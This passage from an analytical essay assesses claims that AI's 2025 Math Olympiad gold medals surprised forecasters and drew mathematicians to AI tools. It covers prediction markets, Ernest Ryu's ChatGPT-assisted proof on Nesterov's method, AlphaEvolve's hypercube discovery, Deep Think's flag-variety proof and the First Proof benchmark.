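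The two numbers are therefore compatible. Suppose a trader accepted Burnham's 70% estimate for AlphaProof, ignored every other system, and saw a 55% chance that Google would enter it, keep to the time limit and announce the result in time. That trader would have put the chance of gold at 0.70 × 0.55, or about 38%.

Markets with real money can mislead for a similar reason. One Manifold trader noticed that real-money markets showed about 30% when Manifold showed 70%, and another replied that those markets were probably about open-source AI. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records a market with 929 traders and about $1 million in trades, where "Yes" shares sold for as little as a tenth of a cent. But "Yes" would win only if one of two prize competitions announced a winner, and one of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open source before the contest began. We can therefore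 infer very little from the price about whether people expected a company's private system to score 35.

After Wei announced OpenAI's result, the price in the longer-running Manifold market jumped to 93%. Christiano eventually confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won, and the market closed in December.

### A language model, writing in prose

Burnham expected much less from language models. He gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. He gave only a 5% chance that one would either solve Problem 3 or 6, usually the two hardest, or find a qualitatively creative solution to any problem.

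Two companies' models solved five of the six problems. A system that solves five must have solved Problem 3 or Problem 6, so Burnham's 5% estimate implies that he saw at most a 5% chance of any language model solving five.

Part of this miss was luck. Burnham noted afterwards that over 15% of the contestants had solved Problem 3, a higher share than in any of the previous ten years. He called the result clear progress but "not *too* surprising", and said he had not expected language models to get better at proofs so soon. He had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but Google won gold with Deep Think instead.

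Many of the Manifold traders were also thinking of AlphaProof. One argued that formal systems were best for proofs. Another thought the most likely winner was "something like AlphaProof". In a later note on Manifold, Christiano recalled that his main worry in 2022 had been that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low cutoff. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, and none did in 2025.

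The people building OpenAI's model had doubts too. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Wei said that in his first week at the company, Noam Brown asked him when a model would win gold, and he thought 2025 was "really unlikely". Sheryl Hsu said that a month or two before the contest, the model still had to improve quite a bit. Around then, Brown offered to bet on gold. A colleague said he would happily take the other side at two-to-one odds, which implies he put the chance of gold below one in three, but then declined because betting against the team would be bad for morale.

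These recollections come from the winners, who had reason to exaggerate the odds against them. But Brown also said in the announcement that the result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI, which is consistent with many colleagues having doubted the team's new technique. If people inside the company were unsure, outsiders had little way of knowing.

At least one group did expect a language model to succeed soon. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was 21 November 2025, but it came from only 15 forecasters. They put a quarter of the probability before 21 June 2025, when the 2025 exam had not yet taken place, so some of them must have been counting on success with older problems, which a model could have seen in training.

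### What mathematicians expected

None of these forecasts came from a sample of mathematicians, so the evidence about what mathematicians expected is anecdotal. One Manifold trader bet against gold after hearing Terence Tao on Lex Fridman's podcast. Tao's remarks weren't a forecast, but the trader took them to imply that AI couldn't solve the problems in the time allowed.

Some mathematicians were prepared for a strong result. Buzzard and Myers, for example, were debating before the exam how to judge AI entries. They may not have expected gold, but they must have thought the companies' scores would be worth arguing about.

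The experience of Christiano, who competed at the IMO in 2008, suggests why other mathematicians might have been less prepared. His first reaction in 2021 was that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, without any new progress in AI. He later called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Other mathematicians could have made the same mistake if they remembered struggling with Olympiad problems and never asked which ones a machine might find easy.

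People can also be shocked by something they saw coming. David White, who considers himself a professional mathematician, called OpenAI's result "a gut punch" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He was grieving for a skill that had been part of his identity, but he also wrote that the result "isn't news, exactly", because AI systems had been handling steadily longer tasks and this one had arrived on schedule. Other mathematicians weren't impressed, according to the headline of Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Most of their doubts were about research, though, so they don't show that anyone had predicted the score.

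Kakaes's claim that few people expected such rapid progress is well supported for forecasters in 2022. It also holds for 2025 if "the programs" means language models, which most of the mathematicians in the feature use. It is too strong if it means that an AI gold medal of any kind was unexpected, since traders had put the chance well above 50% only months earlier. It is plausible that mathematicians as a group were "shocked", but their surprise has not been measured. Those who had last looked at AI in 2022 had the most reason to be shocked, and their surprise would partly reflect the progress they had missed since then, not just how fast AI had improved that summer.

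## Whether the results made mathematicians try AI

A mathematician can be shocked by an Olympiad score and still carry on working as before. The attention claim therefore holds only if mathematicians noticed the results, some of them tried AI because of the results, and those people kept using it because it helped.

Tao, Buzzard and Riehl all commented publicly on the results within weeks. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025), a guide to using language models in research that covers developments up to 2 August, named Gemini Deep Think and AlphaEvolve as breakthroughs. But these people were already following AI, so their reactions are little evidence of how colleagues who weren't following it responded.

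There is also evidence that AI helped people who used it. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that he now spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. Williamson can do an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken two weeks. Vakil thought one of his papers might well not exist without AI.

Quanta's account is weakest in its claim that mathematicians tried AI because of the Olympiad. Kakaes writes that mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone "started playing around with them", but nobody in the feature clearly fits that description. Williamson had already worked with AI for years. Ellenberg and his colleagues turned to AlphaEvolve in October 2025, which fits the timing, but Kakaes doesn't mention the contest as a reason. Ryu is the only other possible example.

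Kakaes mostly interviewed people who already work with AI, so the interviews would have sounded much the same even if ninety of a hundred mathematicians who tried it that autumn had given up.

### The problem Ernest Ryu chose

Ryu was a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, working on optimisation, which includes the problem of finding the lowest point of a function *f* of many variables. The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) points in the steepest uphill direction at *x*, so each step goes the opposite way:

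*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − (1/*L*)∇*f*(*x*ₖ)

The number *L* limits how quickly the slope of *f* can change, and dividing by it keeps the steps from being too long. If *f* is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), then after *k* steps *f* is above its minimum by at most a constant times 1/*k*.

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a faster method, which adds momentum:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *y*ₖ − (1/*L*)∇*f*(*y*ₖ)

*y*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ₊₁ + ((*t*ₖ − 1)/*t*ₖ₊₁)(*x*ₖ₊₁ − *x*ₖ)

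The first line is an ordinary downhill step, taken from *y*ₖ. The second continues some way in the direction of the last move. A standard choice is *t*₀ = 1 and *t*ₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4*t*ₖ²))/2. The fraction in front of the last bracket is then 0, followed by about 0.28, 0.43 and 0.53, and eventually gets close to 1, so the method carries over increasingly more of its previous movement. The bound on the height now shrinks like 1/*k*², so ten times as many steps make the bound a hundred times smaller.

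The open question was whether the points *x*ₖ converge to a single point, which is called point convergence. Kakaes describes it as whether the method eventually reaches the optimal value, but mathematicians already knew that it does, as Jang and Ryu (2025) explain in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*.

The difference matters when *f* has more than one lowest point. In a bowl with a flat, circular bottom, a ball could keep getting closer to the height of the bottom while drifting forever, without approaching any one spot. Plain gradient descent can't do this, but momentum might have made it possible.

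Researchers often study a simpler version in which the separate steps become smooth motion. The position *X*(*t*) then obeys

*X*″ + (*r*/*t*)*X*′ + ∇*f*(*X*) = 0

This describes something like a ball rolling downhill with friction that weakens over time. Nesterov's method corresponds to *r* = 3. For *r* above 3, mathematicians had proved that the ball settles at one point, by showing that two integrals are finite:

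∫ *t*(*f*(*X*) − *f*\*) d*t* and ∫ *t*‖*X*′‖² d*t*

Here *f*\* is the minimum value of *f*. The techniques that establish this fail at *r* = 3. Jang and Ryu suspect that the integrals may be infinite there even when the ball settles. If so, the usual strategy would not work, and they think this may partly explain why the problem stayed open for so long.

### The proof

The proof for smooth motion avoids those integrals and is surprisingly short. It uses a cluster point, a place the ball keeps coming back to, as closely as we like, however long we wait.

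1. For any lowest point *z*, define the energy *E*_*z*(*t*) = *t*²(*f*(*X*) − *f*\*) + ½‖*tX*′ + 2(*X* − *z*)‖². Earlier work had shown that this never increases. It can't be negative, so it approaches a limit.
2. The ball stays within a bounded region, so it has at least one cluster point. Suppose it has two, *a* and *b*. Both must be lowest points, because the ball's height approaches the minimum.
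3. Subtract the energy for *b* from the energy for *a*, and call the difference *H*(*t*). The terms containing *f* cancel, and so do the terms in the square of the speed. If *h*(*t*) = ‖*X* − *a*‖² − ‖*X* − *b*‖², what remains is the simple equation *th*′ + 2*h* = *H*.
4. Both energies approach limits, so *H* does too. The equation then forces *h* to approach half of that limit.
5. But whenever the ball is near *a*, *h* is close to −‖*a* − *b*‖², and whenever it is near *b*, *h* is close to +‖*a* − *b*‖². A quantity with a single limit can't keep returning to two different values, so *a* and *b* must be the same point.

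The crucial move is the subtraction in step 3. It looks obvious once written down, but Jang and Ryu report that Ryu and several other researchers had missed it in earlier attempts.

### Twelve hours with ChatGPT

Ryu worked on the problem for three evenings in October 2025, from his son's bedtime at eight until midnight. He used GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of ChatGPT at the time. About 80% of its arguments were wrong, but some of the wrong ones contained ideas he hadn't seen before. He threw out the errors, put the correct steps into the next prompt and decided when to abandon an approach. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), he also found that the model checked its work better in a new chat than in the one that produced the argument.

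After nearly a dozen approaches, one worked. Accounts differ on how much of the final argument came from the model. According to OpenAI's article, the model made a suggestion that was incorrect as written, and Ryu developed it into a proof. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with producing the final argument. In either case, Ryu had to recognise the good idea among many bad ones.

Ryu announced the proof for smooth motion on the social network X on 21 October. To extend it to Nesterov's actual method, which moves in separate steps, he and his co-author Uijeong Jang gave ChatGPT the finished proof and asked it to adapt the ideas. They announced that result on 24 October and think they could have adapted the proof themselves in a day or two.

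Another group's proof is good evidence that they could. On the same day, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025) completed their own proof for the stepwise method in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*. They had seen Ryu's first post but not the later one. Their result also covers infinite-dimensional spaces and a related method, FISTA. Once the idea for smooth motion was public, experts needed only three days to extend it. Finding that idea was the hard part, and ChatGPT had helped with it.

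The time the model saved is harder to estimate. Ryu had already spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and guessed that he might have needed another month. But he told OpenAI that the extra month "was never going to happen", because he would have given up after three days without progress. The model's steady supply of new ideas kept him going.

The first version of the same paper also claimed partial results for values of *r* from 1 up to 3, but Jang and Ryu later found an error that invalidated the whole argument for these results. They had checked this part less carefully because it wasn't the main result.

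They also report that GPT-5 Pro could prove the smooth case from a single prompt, though it took three tries. The prompt suggested considering pairs of possible cluster points. They call this hint mild, but it leads directly to the comparison that Ryu had missed.

The answer that Jang and Ryu print as a correct proof also has a gap. It assumes that a certain quantity can't fall below some fixed level, but part of that quantity is a subtracted integral, and nobody has shown that this integral stays finite when *r* = 3. The answer's claim that the second of the two integrals above is finite depends on this assumption, and Jang and Ryu suspect that the claim may be false. Their own proof shows how to repair the argument, but the gap is striking in a paper that warns readers about gaps in AI-generated proofs.

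### Why Ryu began

Accounts differ on why Ryu started using AI. In OpenAI's November 2025 article, which doesn't mention the Olympiad, he tested ChatGPT in 2023, found it unreliable, and tried again after hearing about GPT-5's mathematical ability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (February 2026) places the "inflection point" after the arrival of reasoning models and OpenAI's gold-medal score at the Olympiad. In Quanta's April 2026 account, he also took more notice of AI after the Olympiad.

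Ryu himself gave the fullest explanation in the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, released on 28 April 2026. The Olympiad result amazed him, but he didn't think it settled anything about research. People were arguing online about whether ChatGPT could do research mathematics, so he tried a problem of his own to find out.

This is the best direct evidence for the claim about attention. It also suggests a more specific explanation than Kakaes gives: people argued over the score but couldn't settle the argument from the score alone, so Ryu ran an experiment to settle it for himself.

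Ryu's explanation calls for some caution, however, because he had joined OpenAI by the time he gave it, and both of the company's articles credit an OpenAI achievement, GPT-5 in one and the gold-medal score in the other. On the podcast, he also describes the Olympiad score as ChatGPT's, although the model he used in October was different from the one that earned it.

Ryu recalled testing the models on everyday problems, such as splitting the costs of a camping trip or finding a meeting time across time zones, in 2023, 2024 and early 2025. He would probably have tried GPT-5 even if no AI system had entered the Olympiad. He had also been using ChatGPT to prepare lectures, where it sometimes found mistakes in his reasoning or a simpler proof than his own. That gave him a reason unrelated to the contest to try it on research.

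The Olympiad may still have affected when he tried an open problem, or led him to choose a more ambitious one. His case supports the claim that the contest contributed, but it doesn't show that he would have stayed away without it.

### GPT-5 arrived within weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5 just 19 days after announcing its Olympiad score. The timing alone therefore can't show whether someone who started using AI that autumn was responding to the score, the new model, or both.

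Better tools would explain much of what Kakaes describes, because people had dismissed the models for making mistakes. A mathematician who read about the gold medals and opened a chatbot that evening would have found only the older, much weaker models. They might have tried it because of the contest, but would probably have stopped after getting disappointing answers.

GPT-5 was more useful for research than earlier models, though far from reliable. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, September 2025) tested models on 39 research-level problems that required proofs. GPT-5 did best, completely solving 22% of them. At that rate, a mathematician could expect about four failures for every success, roughly the proportion Ryu found in the individual arguments he checked.

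Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar point in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He called the better models "useful research assistants" and said that mathematicians who had tried only earlier versions didn't yet fully appreciate this. On this view, people changed their minds when they used a better model, whatever their reason for trying it.

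The two causes could also have worked together. The Olympiad may have prompted sceptics to try AI again just as GPT-5 appeared and proved useful enough for them to keep using it. In that case, neither alone would have been enough for these sceptics. This version of the attention claim is plausible and fits the evidence best, but it gives the Olympiad much less credit than Kakaes does.

Henkel's guide is a small piece of evidence that the Olympiad results made mathematicians try AI. It covers events only up to 2 August, so at least one mathematician thought AI deserved a practical guide before GPT-5 came out. But AlphaEvolve had appeared in May, so the Olympiad wasn't the only possible reason for writing it.

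By late October there was another possible cause. Ryu's posts drew a lot of public attention, and they described solving an open problem with a model that anyone could pay to use. This was more relevant to working mathematicians than success in a school contest. People who began using AI in November may have been following Ryu's example.

### Mathematicians who were harder to persuade

Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich noticed a change over the course of 2025 but did not tie it to the July Olympiad. He told Quanta Magazine that language models had become "good conversation partners", even though they rarely gave him the full answer. They still made basic errors that no trained person would make, sometimes alongside correct ideas that were subtle and original.

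Schmitt thinks mathematicians differ in how much nonsense they can tolerate from the models. Some give up, while others, including Schmitt, put up with "the pain of talking to this bullshitting model" for an occasional good idea. If he is right, two people could hear the same news, try the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025) set out his views in August 2025, a month after the Olympiad. He knew that the models could now solve a decent number of Olympiad problems, and he had already tried GPT-5, but he considered them incapable of a real back-and-forth conversation about anything technical.

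He did find them useful for writing code, making diagrams and searching the literature. He once suspected that every connected graph should have a natural vector space whose dimension equals the graph's number of spanning trees. This would have been hard to find with keywords, but a model suggested several papers that contained exactly what he wanted.

Models' proofs were harder to check than human ones, which usually have only a few places where an error is likely. In a model's proof, any line might be wrong. Pixton had seen one that split a problem into odd and even values of *n* and then, in the even case, relied on the unjustified assumption that *n*/2 was odd, which left out numbers divisible by 4. He found that even the correct proofs used standard techniques in uncreative ways.

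His experience doesn't fit the claim that the Olympiad results drew mathematicians to AI. He had been experimenting with AI for three years, so the contest can't have prompted him to start, and a model's success at Olympiad problems didn't make it useful to him for proofs.

A year later Pixton (2026) updated these notes under the same title. By then he used language models fairly often, but he didn't think they had sped up his research by more than about 15%. They save time on code and literature searches, which were never a large part of his work. Most of his time goes into understanding the mathematics, and he thinks some uses of AI first did him more good than harm there in 2026.

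In the modest example he gives, he asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he had suggested. The first of the proof's four steps contained a small observation he hadn't made. The other three relied on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and he spent several days on them before replacing them with a better argument of his own. He concluded that he would have been better off taking the first observation and ignoring the rest.

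Emily Riehl, who wants AI proofs to be formally verifiable, also noticed the Olympiad but wasn't won over. In Scientific American in August 2025, she agreed that the models' reasoning had improved "rather dramatically". But she had already tried what she calls vibe proving, chatting with a model about a conjecture as one would with a colleague. The answers tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of research.

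Riehl works on infinite-dimensional categories, a very abstract kind of algebraic structure. Every model she asked wrongly assumed that one part of the theory works the same way for these as it does for ordinary categories. A high score on school problems gave her no reason to think the models had stopped making this mistake. She didn't think AI was ready for her own problems yet.

A larger set of interviews suggests that mathematicians' practice was changing more quietly than Kakaes's feature implies. *The Social Proof*, a write-up from December 2025, draws on a year of interviews with 30 mathematicians, from PhD students to emeritus professors. Over that year, outright hostility to AI softened into acceptance that it was good for some tasks. Mathematicians used it to typeset handwritten notes in LaTeX, write short programs and prove small technical lemmas.

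Mathematicians also had plenty of complaints about AI. Thomas Bitoun used Gemini to find a reference that even experts hadn't been able to give him, but the same answer included another reference that didn't exist. Thomas Leblé disliked having to recheck a whole new block of text after every small correction.

The softening fits Kakaes's timeline, but the questionnaire covered only whether people had used AI and how it had gone, not what had made them start. The interviewer mentions the Olympiad when describing the publicity around AI, but none of the quoted mathematicians gives it as a reason for changing their habits.

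### Surveys

To collect broader evidence, Shanda Li, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked a forum of Lean users on 26 October 2025 how they used AI, or why they didn't (*Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics*, Li, 2025). *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 that is probably the same one, since Li is a co-author.

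The survey had only 31 usable responses, mainly from people recruited through mailing lists and X, so we can't infer from it how common AI use was among mathematicians. It is more informative about why people tolerated the tools. Among those who used AI at least sometimes, 73% complained that it was unreliable. They hadn't waited for it to become reliable, which fits Schmitt's description better than the idea that sceptics came back because the models had become dependable.

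Collins and colleagues also tested whether AI helped. Seven people each translated six proofs into Lean, three proofs with any tools they liked and three without AI. Access to tools raised the chance of a correct translation by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. It had no clear effect on how long the work took. This controlled experiment found a real benefit for translating known proofs, which is a very different task from finding new ones.

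In February 2026 OpenAI said that more than a million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced topics in science and mathematics. Without a figure from before July 2025 or a separate count of mathematicians, this number can't show whether the Olympiad made any difference.

By the autumn of 2026, AI use was common among the young mathematicians who answered the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues. Of 268 respondents, 227 named tasks for which they used AI, and most of the others used it very little. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid with their own money, which suggests that they found the tools worth having.

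Some respondents who found AI useful weren't enthusiastic about it. One turned to AI for technical lemmas "more than I would like". Another had written up several proofs that AI had discovered, and thought the papers were good for a CV but wasn't proud of them. Some people may therefore keep using AI partly because they have to compete with colleagues who do.

Brandenberger and colleagues also list the events that led them to run the survey. The earliest is OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, ten months after the Olympiad.

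## Whether contest skill carried over to research

Kakaes never infers research ability from the Olympiad score, but July 2025 is a better tipping point if the two are related. If AI systems used the same skills to score 35 points and to produce the research results in the feature, the contest gave the public an early look at those skills. The contest was at most good publicity if different systems produced those results in different ways.

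### What research asks for that a contest doesn't

Olympiad organizers choose the problems for contestants and make sure each one has a short solution. Researchers have no such assurance, because a conjecture may be false, require a theory that nobody has invented, or turn out to be the wrong thing to ask.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *First Proof* that an exam can test only the last stage of research, when the question and the framework are already in place. They use the Poincaré conjecture as an example. Grigori Perelman's proof depended on earlier work by William Thurston, who developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton, who worked out how to describe such objects changing over time. They call contest questions "an artificial domain" that doesn't reflect what researchers do.

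Two mathematicians had made related arguments within days of the 2025 results. Kevin Buzzard's came from experience, as Scientific American reported. He had won an IMO gold medal himself, and when he arrived at Cambridge as a student he was in no position to help the researchers there. As an argument about AI, this has three steps:

1. A gold-medal score shows mastery of Olympiad problems.
2. People who have that mastery and little else can't yet contribute to research.
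3. So the score gives no reason to think that an AI system can contribute either.

The second step is true of people, but largely because a new student hasn't learned the subject. People take years to absorb the definitions and theorems of a research field, but a language model has already read a great many of them. No person combines a medallist's problem-solving ability with that much reading, so we can't judge from Buzzard's experience how useful such a system would be. The argument is still a reason not to assume that a system that can win a medal can also do research. Davis and Marcus cited Buzzard for that weaker point.

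In an argument that Willison reproduces, Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Long projects require skills that a short exam hardly tests, such as planning far ahead and staying consistent. They are also harder to train for, because it is unclear what to reward and there is little data. Litt thought that some or all of these obstacles might be overcome soon, or might have been already, but he advised against reading too much into one amazing result.

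AI should struggle as soon as a problem needs advanced mathematics if Buzzard's comparison holds for machines, but if Litt is right about the obstacles, it should solve advanced problems that have short solutions and fail at long projects.

### AlphaEvolve

Two of the main research cases in Kakaes's feature used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has little in common with the ones that took the exam. It works in a loop:

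1. The user supplies an evaluator, a program that gives any proposed mathematical object a score.
2. Gemini writes a Python program that builds such objects or searches for them.
3. The evaluator scores whatever that program produces.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the most successful programs, and Gemini modifies them to make the next generation.

Suppose we want to place as many points as possible on a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The evaluator rejects any arrangement that contains such a triangle and otherwise counts the points. On a 2 × 2 grid the best score is two, because any three corners of a square form an isosceles triangle. On a large grid nobody can check every arrangement, but a clever search program may find a better one than the best known.

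This loop never has to produce a proof. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians, states that AlphaEvolve isn't a general-purpose problem solver. They designed their experiments around its strength, constructing complicated objects with good numerical properties. AlphaEvolve might have helped with the Olympiad's Problem 6 by looking for arrangements with few tiles, but it could not have written the other half of the solution, a proof that no arrangement uses fewer.

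The group tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine, it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. He and his colleagues, who weren't experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each.

This record is better than most success stories because it includes the failures. But the mathematicians chose problems they could express as a score, so we can't conclude that AI would do equally well on 67 random problems. They had also finished these trials by late May 2025, about seven weeks before the Olympiad, so AI was already improving research results, by a different method, before any system had reached a gold-medal score.

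### Hypercubes in a deck of cards

The second AlphaEvolve case began after the Olympiad, in October 2025, and concerns the possible orders of a deck of cards. Three cards have six possible orders: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. A pair of cards is "inverted" if the higher one comes first. Mathematicians draw an arrow from one order to another when swapping two cards creates exactly one more inverted pair. The Bruhat interval between two orders contains every order on the paths from the first to the second, including both ends.

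For example, arrows lead from 213 to 231 and 312, and from each of those to 321. So the interval between 213 and 321 has four members, which the arrows connect in a square.

To see why, suppose we start with 123 and swap the last two cards, then the first two, then the last two again. We always make the middle swap, but the other two are optional.

| First move | Middle move | Last move | Result |
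|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 213 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 312 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 231 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 321 |

Two independent choices give the four corners of a square, three give the eight corners of a cube, and *d* choices give the 2^*d* corners of a *d*-dimensional hypercube. Most intervals aren't hypercubes. For example, the interval from 123 to 321 contains all six orders, and no hypercube has six corners.

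Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues were looking for intervals with a large *d*-invariant, a loose measure of an interval's complexity, rather than for hypercubes. Ellenberg asked DeepMind's Adam Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight, and AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines. As the mathematicians tried to understand it, Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2.

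*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) proves that when *n* is a power of 2, those five lines give a hypercube whose dimension is of order *n* log *n*, which is within a constant factor of the largest possible. The paper also identifies the hypercube's corners as orderings with a property already known in numerical integration and mathematical finance.

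With four cards, this property means each half of the deck gets one card from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4}. The 16 such orders, from 1324 to 4231, form a four-dimensional hypercube. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been in front of mathematicians' noses for 50 years.

AlphaEvolve found a pattern that worked for the deck sizes it tested. The mathematicians recognised the hypercube and proved that the pattern works in general. This nearly reverses the roles at the Olympiad, where people provide the statement and the contestant provides the proof. AlphaEvolve contributed to an earlier stage of research by finding something worth proving.

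The discovery has since become a research topic. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) studies magic words, which are recipes roughly like those in the table. Every interval with a magic word is a hypercube, and the conjecture is that every hypercube has one. The conjecture holds for all decks of up to six cards.

### Vakil's maps and Deep Think

The case most closely linked to July 2025 is a proof about maps into flag varieties. A flag is a set of nested spaces, such as a line through the origin inside a plane through the origin, and a flag variety is the space of all flags. Ravi Vakil, Jim Bryan and Balázs Elek wanted to know how many ways there are to map a sphere (to an algebraic geometer, the projective line) into this space. They replaced ordinary numbers with a finite system of *q* numbers to count the maps exactly.

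In the simplest case, each map is a fraction *f*/*g*, where *f* is a polynomial of degree *d* that starts with *x*^*d*, *g* has lower degree, and the two have no common factor. There are *q*^*d* choices for *f* and the same number for *g*, which makes *q*^(2*d*) pairs. One pair in every *q* has a common factor, so (*q* − 1)*q*^(2*d*−1) maps remain. With *q* = *d* = 2, this leaves 8 of the 16 pairs.

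For bigger flags, the three mathematicians conjectured that the answer is always the number of invertible *n* × *n* matrices multiplied by a power of *q*, as long as the degrees at each level of the flag are all different and in the right order. They had found strong numerical evidence for this with ordinary algebra software. They then worked with Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, who were working at DeepMind, to look for a proof using Deep Think and FullProof, an unpublished mathematical system that Salafatinos had developed. Both systems were built on Gemini.

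Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026) describe what happened in unusual detail in *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps*. They gave the two systems a series of problems, starting with small cases and ending with the conjecture. Neither system had internet access.

1. The systems proved some of the smaller cases, including the general formula for flags in three-dimensional space. They couldn't extend these proofs to the full conjecture, even with their earlier solutions in front of them.
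2. The mathematicians studied the successful proofs and noticed a key step. The number of ways to add the next layer of the flag did not depend on the shape of the layer already chosen.
3. They realised that this should hold at every level. One could then build the flag layer by layer and multiply the number of choices.
4. They wrote a new ladder that hinted at this strategy, and the systems completed the proof.
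5. Given the earlier solutions, the systems also proved a stronger theorem, of which the counting formula is one consequence. When the mathematicians asked whether an even stronger statement was true, the model found a counterexample.

The systems clearly did more than fill in routine details, since their proof of a small case contained the idea that led to the general one. But it was people who recognized that the idea was general. Deep Think and FullProof worked best when someone had stated the problem precisely and suggested an approach, conditions much closer to an exam than to the start of a research project.

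The exam entry and the flag proof are better seen as two products of one line of development than as cause and effect, despite the shared name. DeepMind's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that trusted testers had Deep Think in June 2025, before the contest. Google's *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) collects other Deep Think results from computer science, economics and physics. It concludes enthusiastically that the models have become expert-level collaborators, but also stresses that none of these successes was autonomous.

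Ernest Ryu's optimisation proof is less closely connected to the contest. He used GPT-5 Pro, and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI had said that GPT-5 didn't have the new abilities of the company's Olympiad model.

### First Proof

People decided to write about all these cases only after AI had succeeded. Litt wasn't yet very impressed in January 2026, when he put the models' overall performance at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. A fairer test would fix the questions first and then measure how many AI could answer.

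Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians set such a test in February 2026. Each of the ten questions had come up in one member's research, and that member had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared in public. The group posted the proofs in encrypted form and released the key on 13 February, which gave everyone about a week. No AI company paid for the project or employed any of its members.

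Question 6, one of the easier ones to explain, is about networks of points joined by lines. Each point has a number, and each line contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its ends. A group of points is "ε-light" if the lines inside the group contribute at most a fraction ε of the total from all lines, whatever the numbers are. In a network of 100 points with every pair joined, any 10 points form a 0.1-light group. The question is whether there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every network of *N* points has an ε-light group of at least *c*ε*N* points.

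Like most of the ten, this question doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no. In other ways, First Proof still resembled a contest. Each question fitted on a page, and entrants knew that a short proof would settle it. Many of the questions were lemmas from longer papers and wouldn't be worth publishing separately. The group had chosen the last and most clearly defined stage of research because it was the easiest to measure.

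Before releasing the questions, the group gave many of them to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt each, and both models struggled. Seven months after the contest, Gemini 3 Deep Think, the public successor to DeepMind's Olympiad system, therefore could not reliably answer research questions on its own.

#### The companies' entries

OpenAI entered an unreleased model and first expected six of its answers to be right, those to questions 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It withdrew its claim to question 2 after other mathematicians examined the proof, leaving five.

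DeepMind entered Aletheia, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as a research agent with Deep Think as its reasoning engine. It proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks and corrects it, and can search the web to confirm that the theorems it cites exist. Most of the experts DeepMind consulted accepted Aletheia's answers to questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, though they disagreed about question 8.

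Smaller teams also took part. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed solutions to questions 3 and 10, subject to checking, and reported that a single prompt wasn't enough.

The stated aim was to find out what AI could do "without an expert in the loop", but OpenAI's entry didn't quite meet that standard. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying it ran the model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. The article calls this strictly against the rules. The organisers' paper is milder, asking participants to share a full transcript if possible, and the organisers later said they had enforced no rules about how people worked on the questions. Whether or not OpenAI broke the rules, choosing which strategy to retry is part of solving a problem,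 and its staff did some of that.

#### Why nobody has an exact score

The organisers didn't grade the answers, so the total depends on what one counts. DeepMind's entry alone gives six. Adding OpenAI's answers to questions 4 and 6 gives eight, or seven for anyone who rejects the disputed answer to question 8. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that AI had solved as many as eight "at least partially", and Kakaes's "over half" holds on any of these counts. But a combined total makes the technology look better than it was, because no single system solved eight.

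Two questions also had precedents. Question 9 turned out to have an almost identical proof in the literature, so a correct answer could have come more from search than from reasoning. Martin Hairer, who wrote question 1, once had a sketch of the answer on his website, but neither company solved that question.

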